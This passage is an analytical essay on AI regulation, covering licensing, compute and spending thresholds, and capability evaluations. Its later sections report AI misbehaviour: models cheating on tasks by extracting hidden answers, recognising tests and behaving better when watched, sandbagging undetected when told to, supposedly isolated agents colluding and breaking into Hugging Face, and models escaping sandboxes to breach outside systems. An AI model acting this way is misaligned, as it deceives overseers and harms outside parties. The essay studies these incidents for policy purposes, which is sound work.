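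| The training run | The developer's plans and its protection against theft | Abilities that appear only after training |
| The release | Tests of the finished model | Theft or harmful use before release |
| The data centre | Its customers and the size of their computing jobs | What a job produces, or work done elsewhere |

A later proposal from four other senators, described in the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, would have combined these options, putting hardware, development and deployment under federal oversight, but only for the largest and most advanced models.

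A licence for release is the closest to familiar product regulation, but it doesn't cover what a developer does with a model before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for six months to write software for the next model, and applies for a release licence in July. If a foreign government steals the model in March, or the model has been putting flaws into the company's software, the regulator learns of it too late. Unlike an unapproved drug stored in a company's freezer, which affects nobody, an unreleased AI model can already be in use on thousands of the company's computers.

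Anderljung and colleagues saw this problem, noting that developers use models internally and test them with paid workers before wide release, and might never release some models at all. A company could, for example, keep a model to itself and sell only the inventions the model produces. By October 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, revelations about AI agents escaping their developers' control had intensified security concerns in Washington. A release licence would not cover agents that a developer runs for its own purposes.

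As a remedy, they proposed a second licence, for development. An applicant might have to show that it can protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. They pointed to two US precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and a laboratory must register before it works with a select agent.

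A regulator cannot test a model before it exists, so to grant a development licence it would have to judge the developer's plans and procedures. This makes the licence a form of management-based regulation, and its effectiveness depends on whether the company follows its own plan.

### What makes drug approval work

Marcus's comparison with the FDA became popular, and Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined it in detail in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the agency. He and Ezell call the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step.

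The tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A drug company tests more than it otherwise would, and follows the regulator's methods, because it cannot sell the drug without the right results. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, since much of its future profit depends on drugs the agency has not yet approved.

A regulator needs a clear object to approve, and for drugs this is usually the molecule. Doctors can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because the patients all took the same substance. An AI model is much harder to define, because its developer may retrain it slightly or a customer may connect it to software that lets it browse the web and run programs. Either change can create new risks, and the regulator has to decide whether the result is still the model it approved.

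Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They look for liver damage because many drugs strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the risk for similar patients is below about one in 1,000. A developer whose model refuses 3,000 dangerous questions cannot draw the same conclusion, because an attacker will keep trying new wordings until one works. There is also no agreed list of harms to look for in AI models. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests of these models to the stress tests of US financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

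Licensing would also be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and hundreds of patients, and insurers pay only for drugs they recognise. AI developers can test in private, and many are reluctant to share the results. Even the FDA struggles to get tests done once it has approved a drug. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later.

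Frontier AI meets some of the conditions for approval regulation. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and those runs use enough computing power for a data centre operator to notice them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore do not rule out approval regulation, but they conclude that the conditions for it may not exist yet, and that the worst obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic harm.

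Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the FDA took decades to acquire its powers. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works in 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting requirements and learn from them. But Congress strengthened drug law after disasters that the country survived, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to correct the rules.

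### Training compute as the trigger

Training compute has two advantages as a proxy for a model's danger. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and it requires expensive hardware that is hard to hide.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for training an AI model. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results, but did not need permission to proceed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

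The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US order's. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold, so the EU rule depends less on the number than the US order did.

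Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six.

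In July 2024 the technology company Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The model therefore used almost four times as much compute as the EU threshold, but only 38% of the US order's threshold.

### Why similar compute can mean different abilities

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take only

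10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴

three years later, less than half the EU threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and with the slowest halving time in their range, 14 months, the figure would be 1.7 × 10²⁵. Even so, a model as able as those the US order was meant to catch would then need only a sixth of the compute.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it runs. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Both did very well at mathematics and programming. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan use o1-mini to show how a training-compute threshold can miss a capable model. They cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, but warn that the figure could be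 wrong. A model of that size would have to be trained on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

A third method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's own much larger model, R1. DeepSeek reported that the small model beat o1-mini on several tests. Alibaba had trained the original on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the extra training added so little that the model stayed below both thresholds.

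A law could count the compute that produced the training examples, and the EU Act's preamble says that synthetic data counts. But a developer that copies answers from a rival's public chatbot will not know how much compute the rival used. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a precise definition would have to settle, such as whether a failed training run counts and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release or a new design that an earlier, regulated model discovered. If each US state answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them just under the threshold.

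These faults do less damage if crossing the threshold only requires a developer to test its model, because wasting some money on an unnecessary test is better than banning a useful product. But the threshold still fails if a dangerous model falls below it and nobody tests it.

### The same problem with fast computers

Computing thresholds become outdated as hardware improves. The US limit on computer exports rose from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2000. The 1991 limit was the speed of a supercomputer, but within three years manufacturers were selling high-end workstations that were nearly as fast.

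By 1996 the government had separate limits for civilian and military buyers. In countries such as China and Russia, civilian customers could buy machines of up to 7,000 million operations per second without a licence, and military customers could buy machines of up to 2,000 million. Ordinary products soon caught up again. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer because the export rules restricted its sale to dozens of countries.

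Congress made the limits slower to change. It was worried about sales to weapons laboratories in China and Russia. From 1998, it required exporters to notify the government when selling those and similar countries computers that could perform more than 2,000 million operations per second. The president could raise that level only 180 days after telling Congress. Chip makers could release a faster processor in that time, and in 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

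Clusters were the greater problem, and raising the limit did not address them. A buyer could link ten machines rated at 10,000 million operations per second, each below the 1999 limit of 12,300 million, and get a combined rating of up to 100,000 million. In December 2000 Congress's auditors concluded that this made controls on individual machines ineffective. The government still raised the limit again in 2002, to 190,000 million, before changing the measure in 2006.

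The new measure, adjusted peak performance, gave more weight to computers that a cluster of ordinary machines could not easily replace:

APP = Σ (w × r).

Here r is each processor's peak rate of precise (64-bit) arithmetic, and the total covers all the processors in the machine. The weight w is 0.9 for vector processors, specialised chips common in purpose-built supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. With a limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, a machine with vector processors was controlled above about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, and one with other processors above 2.5 trillion.

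This was a better proxy because it reflected what foreign buyers could not easily get in other ways. It still needed updating, and by 2018 the limit had risen to 29 trillion, nearly forty times the 2006 figure.

An AI threshold may be even harder to maintain than the export limit, which only had to rise as fast computers became common. A single AI threshold cannot both rise as computing gets cheaper, so that it does not cover ordinary companies, and fall as algorithms improve, so that it does not miss dangerous models.

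### Objections to licensing

Licensing has a fixed cost that hurts small firms most. If an application and the staff to support it cost $20 million a year, that would be 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller applicants. A high threshold is simpler, because a firm that cannot afford a frontier training run would not need a licence. But it does little for a firm just above the threshold that has far less revenue than its competitors.

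Established companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves. Regulators who know less than the industry have to rely on it for advice, and some of them will hope to work there later. Altman's proposal attracted this suspicion because OpenAI was one of the companies best placed to get a licence. His later change of tone makes it less likely that he saw licensing mainly as protection from competitors, though it doesn't prove what his motives were in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues recommend waiting periods before regulators can join the companies they regulated, and they want independent experts and a wide range of groups to help draft the rules. These measures help, but regulators would still have some reason to tolerate the concentration that critics fear, because approval regulation may work best, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest, when there are few firms to watch.

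In the United States, licensing could also conflict with the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

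Defenders of licensing can reply that a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and that courts have let the government restrict software because of what it does. This reply is strong when applied to a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, but weaker when applied to a researcher who publishes a model for others to study. A licence for data centres or for a company's security would avoid most of the problem, since it would not require permission to publish.

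The last objection is that licensing delays benefits. Suppose a new model would bring benefits of $2 billion a month and a review takes three months. The delay costs $6 billion. If the catastrophe that the regulator fears would cost $1 trillion, the review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

$6 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.6 percentage points.

A reduction of that size is plausible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for most models, which supports limiting licensing to the most dangerous few. The argument is hard to settle because the calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. A review in one country also does little if a developer elsewhere releases a similar model without one.

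### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep the focus on the most advanced AI but base regulation on the developer rather than the model. They suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current year. Their main example of the older approach is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train.

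Some writers argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, because a customer depends on how the company monitors its systems, controls access to them and responds to attacks. It makes sense to regulate a drug itself, since little that the manufacturer does can make it more dangerous once it is on the pharmacy shelf. US law mostly regulates banks rather than their products, because a bank's mistakes can make those products unsafe overnight.

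A law aimed at the company also covers dangers that are not properties of any one model. A developer might fail to protect a secret technique from spies, combine two models that are each fairly harmless on their own, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Such a law does not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. It could instead require the developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and to disclose major decisions between reports.

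A law could instead cover any developer whose model shows dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would reward companies for not testing for those abilities. A developer that never tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon would avoid regulation.

A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few large AI developers that such a split would be noticed. Small firms might also eventually build very dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, beyond making society more resistant to attack.

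The proposed spending threshold is still the better starting point, because a regulator can identify the biggest spenders more easily than it can decide how to count the compute in a distilled model. But spending is also a proxy. A billion dollars will buy more capability each year, and someone has to decide which research counts as advanced AI. A law could reduce these problems by combining compute and spending tests, as the AI company Anthropic proposed in a framework published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

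Anthropic's draft bill does not require a licence. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, whereas a licensing system requires the developer to show first that its model is acceptably safe.

### Proposals in Congress and the position in late 2026

In autumn 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which was narrower than their 2023 framework. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to let the Department of Energy test these models and, on request, hand over the code, training data and parameters. Releasing a covered model without complying would be illegal, even if the developer gave it away.

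The department would try to break each model's safeguards and give the developer a report on the risks. It would also have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. In the meantime, the ban depends on whether a developer takes part, and the bill as Biometric Update describes it sets no standard that a model must meet. The bill therefore includes the compulsory testing that Carpenter and Ezell describe, but not the regulator's power to refuse approval. This is a sensible way to gather evidence before deciding on full licensing, but it might not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in testing.

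The bill has two other weaknesses. The minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which a company earning tens of billions could afford, though a higher fine would be possible. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered models, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The history of computer exports suggests this would be too slow.

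Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposed a much broader system on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

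Her plan goes well beyond safety testing. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate. She is also concerned with harms that a threshold for catastrophic risk would not address. The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) begins with a 19-year-old who died after asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs.

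Jayapal's proposal would license both the company and its riskiest products, which would close some of the gaps in a release licence. But it would also require a charter from even the smallest firms, so the objection about barriers to entry applies much more strongly to it than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's plan. The vote in Congress is its worst feature. American states once granted corporate charters one at a time, but most changed to general rules in the 19th century, partly because companies used money and influence to win favours from legislators. The proposal also does not define "AI company". At the end of November 2026 it was still a framework that Jayapal had not introduced as a bill.

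The United States does not license frontier AI. In October 2026 it still relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to Yeni Şafak. State laws such as California's require developers to disclose information but not to get permission. The EU makes developers notify the Commission and manage risks, but they do not need a licence to train or release a general-purpose model.

China comes closer to licensing AI. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, officials review these services before launch, so the system works much like a release licence. But it has no compute threshold and applies to modest chatbots as well as frontier models. The assessment mainly covers a service's output, including political content, and the rules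 exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

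## Capability evaluation as the trigger for AI rules, 2023 to 2026

Training compute and spending are poor guides to what a particular model can do. A regulator could instead test the model and choose which rules apply based on the result. The largest AI developers already work this way under their own policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. These policies are the best evidence of how a law based on capability tests might work, although they are not laws themselves and each company judges its own models.

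### From a feared harm to a safeguard

To turn an evaluation into a rule, a developer first names a harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and describes a model that could cause it. It then builds test tasks that such a model could do and a weaker one could not. Evaluators try to draw out the ability by giving the model good tools, plenty of time and several attempts, and sometimes by testing a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. If the result crosses a threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards.

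Evaluators can easily miss an ability that a model has. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators gave it the wrong tools, so a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A High model could make cyberattacks easier to scale up. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

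In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on short, well-defined tasks but completed none of the longer attacks in the CyScenarioBench benchmark.

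OpenAI reached the next level within seven months. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it decided that Astra had met the threshold. As evidence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in its training data, because on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

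OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They monitored it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official version. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours. In Irregular's separate tests, Astra solved nine of ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold requires success against "many" such systems, so OpenAI had to use judgement. It was right to choose the stricter level, because wrongly calling Astra Critical would do much less harm than wrongly calling it safe.

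OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes isolated training environments, monitoring that can stop a suspicious task, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In August the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standards. Unlike a release licence, a rule like this covers the period before release.

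### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use existing weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons, which only a few specialists could design.

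Anthropic treats its recent large models as having reached CB-1 and adds filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous biology requests. It has not found that any model reached CB-2. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

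The wording of CB-2 had recently changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But a model that could greatly help an expert team without replacing its best scientist might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one. A legal threshold would need protection against such changes, because the company has the most reason to reword it when a model is close to crossing it.

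Outsiders also find the CB-2 decisions hard to check. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic relied heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human labour. It knew of no new automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since May.

A capability threshold that triggers a safeguard helps only if the safeguard is running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic disclosed in August that, for 11 months, its bioweapon classifiers had not covered exchanges with contractors. Anthropic found the gap itself, but if a law required such filters, an inspector would need to check that they were running.

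### Written tests and a real laboratory

OpenAI has a similar biological threshold, also called High, for models that could give novices meaningful help with known threats. It tests for this with written questions about laboratory work and sets most of its test thresholds at the 80th percentile of expert scores.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
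| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as successes is cautious, since a model that refuses may know the answer. On that basis, Astra passed three of four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. But a model can answer an expert's question correctly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

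*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to figure out which methods and materials to use.

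The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the true rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

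Other results suggest that the models gave some help. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

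The trial's most useful finding is that models with high scores on written biology tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial cannot show that the models of late 2026 are safe, because developers have since replaced the models it used several times. It also tested beginners, so its result does not apply to trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

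The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. A regulator that demanded this kind of proof before acting would always be regulating an earlier generation of models. It makes more sense to use written tests for the immediate decision and laboratory trials to check how far those tests can be trusted.

### One model, three estimates

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and takes no payment for it, measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, known as the 50% time horizon. In simplified form, the curve it fits is

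p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden answers instead of solving the problem. METR normally counts attempts with cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

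For example, suppose k is 1 and a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4 of 10 | 10.7 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 6 | 32 hours |
| Success | 8 of 10 | 64 hours |

The uncertainty is greatest for the best models, because they can already do most of the tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. The middle estimate of 71 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

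METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI. This conclusion may well be right, but the evaluation itself did not establish it.

The estimate a regulator should use depends on the harm it is worried about. A test of useful labour should count cheating as failure, because work obtained by cheating is useless to a company that wants honest research. But in a test of cyber ability, finding a way around the rules may be the skill the regulator wants to measure.

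### Models that recognise a test

A factory needs to know the inspection schedule to run cleaner on the days when samples are taken, but an AI model may work out from the test itself that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests, which suggests that recognizing the tests had improved its results.

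Newer models voice such suspicions more often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about how well Astra would behave, because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness and testing lasted only three days.

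OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. It replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and found about half as many serious problems with Astra. Astra still had fewer when OpenAI left out every case where either model said it suspected a test. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested does not explain the whole improvement. However, OpenAI could exclude only the suspicions that the models wrote down in their reasoning, and it found that Astra's written reasoning was less informative about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

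Awareness of being tested could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody real will be hurt. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that in earlier incidents some models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before breaking their limits. Mistaking a real situation for a test can therefore be dangerous.

The worst case for a capability threshold is a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to do this, it could do so without its monitors catching it. Nobody has shown that Astra does this unprompted, but a regulator that relies on test scores needs evidence that the model was trying to do well.

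### Short-lived tests and slow rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September the foundation scored Astra at 62.7% on its standard set-up and 99.9% on another with features OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it had seen so far.

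The puzzles show how quickly a test can lose its value, though they do not measure danger. The US nuclear regulator took more than seven years to produce Part 53, and a law that named a particular AI test would probably be obsolete in far less time. The gap between Astra's two scores on the same day also shows that a rule would have to specify the set-up as well as the test.

Tests of dangerous abilities lose their usefulness in the same way. By September, OpenAI had retired the tests it used to assess whether a model was High in cybersecurity, because recent models did too well on them. Other tests had flaws. In one biology test, models had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of Astra inferred that only one would, because a label in the test's files included the words "single true".

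The law should define the harm and the level of ability, and an agency should choose the tests and replace them when they become outdated. The US government has given NIST a similar job for the software that screens DNA orders. The AI agency would also have to keep some tests secret, since models may learn the answers to public ones during training.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

From 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of a large group of AI agents, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week, and that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

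METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Other developers had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that three of Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, with the earliest breach in April. In one case, harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 computer systems. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* described breaches that Anthropic and other developers had disclosed, in which models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed.

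OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and held back one large training run until 28 August. It also built a test based on the incident. The test gave a model a very hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

Astra did not repeat that clean result in a different simulation run by the AI Security Institute, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After testers changed the instructions to forbid internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 (0.4%). Because a small change in wording had such a large effect, neither figure is a reliable guide to how often Astra would do this in real use.

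Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside its test environment in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests.

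Evaluating a dangerous AI model is somewhat like altering a virus to find out whether it spreads, because the test can create the hazard it is meant to assess. A law that requires such tests therefore needs containment standards for the developers and outside firms that run them. It should also require those developers and firms to report an escape immediately, as laboratories that hold select agents must.

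### What a safety case would add

An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous without its safeguards, but the developer then has to show that the safeguards are good enough. The developer would make that argument in a safety case, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe several forms it could take in *Safety Cases*. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If the model could cause one, the developer can argue that its controls would prevent it, or that the model would behave well even without them.

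Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case. It divides its argument about misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from known problems. The report also lists what could undermine the argument, including the possibility that the models are more aware of being evaluated than Anthropic believes. Critics can therefore challenge a particular claim instead of the company's general assurance.

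The evidence for such claims is much weaker than the evidence for a fire wall on an oil platform. Engineers can burn the wall and time how long it lasts. For AI safeguards, developers have test results but no long record of how often each one fails in use. On OpenAI's cyber tests, which use prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests. Suppose a separate filter misses 1% of the requests that get past the model. The chance that a request gets past both is

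0.085 × 0.01 = 0.085%, or about one in 1,200.

Someone who tried 10,000 times would succeed about eight times. That estimate assumes the two safeguards fail independently, but an attacker will look for wording that defeats both.

An alignment safety case, which argues that a model can be trusted to behave as intended, is harder still to make, because its main evidence comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests. The field is also new, and METR (2025) planned to begin work on such cases only in 2026.

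AI safety cases also do not yet have an outside reviewer with the power of Britain's offshore regulator, so a developer can approve its own safety case, as the Nimrod team did. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that at the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments before training or internal use, with regulators able to block a model if the risk was unacceptable.

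### Why evaluations still beat compute

Despite these faults, evaluations are a better trigger for safeguards than training compute because they measure dangerous capabilities much more directly. Astra is rated Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in speeding up AI research. Each rating requires different safeguards, and a single compute figure could not distinguish between the three areas.

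Evaluations can also take account of how people use a model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a model that uses more compute per answer might match one trained with a hundred times as much. A training-compute threshold doesn't account for that gain, or for any new abilities from connecting the model to other software, but evaluators can test the model with the extra compute and software in place. Anthropic has also released the same underlying model in two versions, one with strict safeguards for general use and one with fewer for approved customers. These versions pose different risks to the public even though their training compute is the same.

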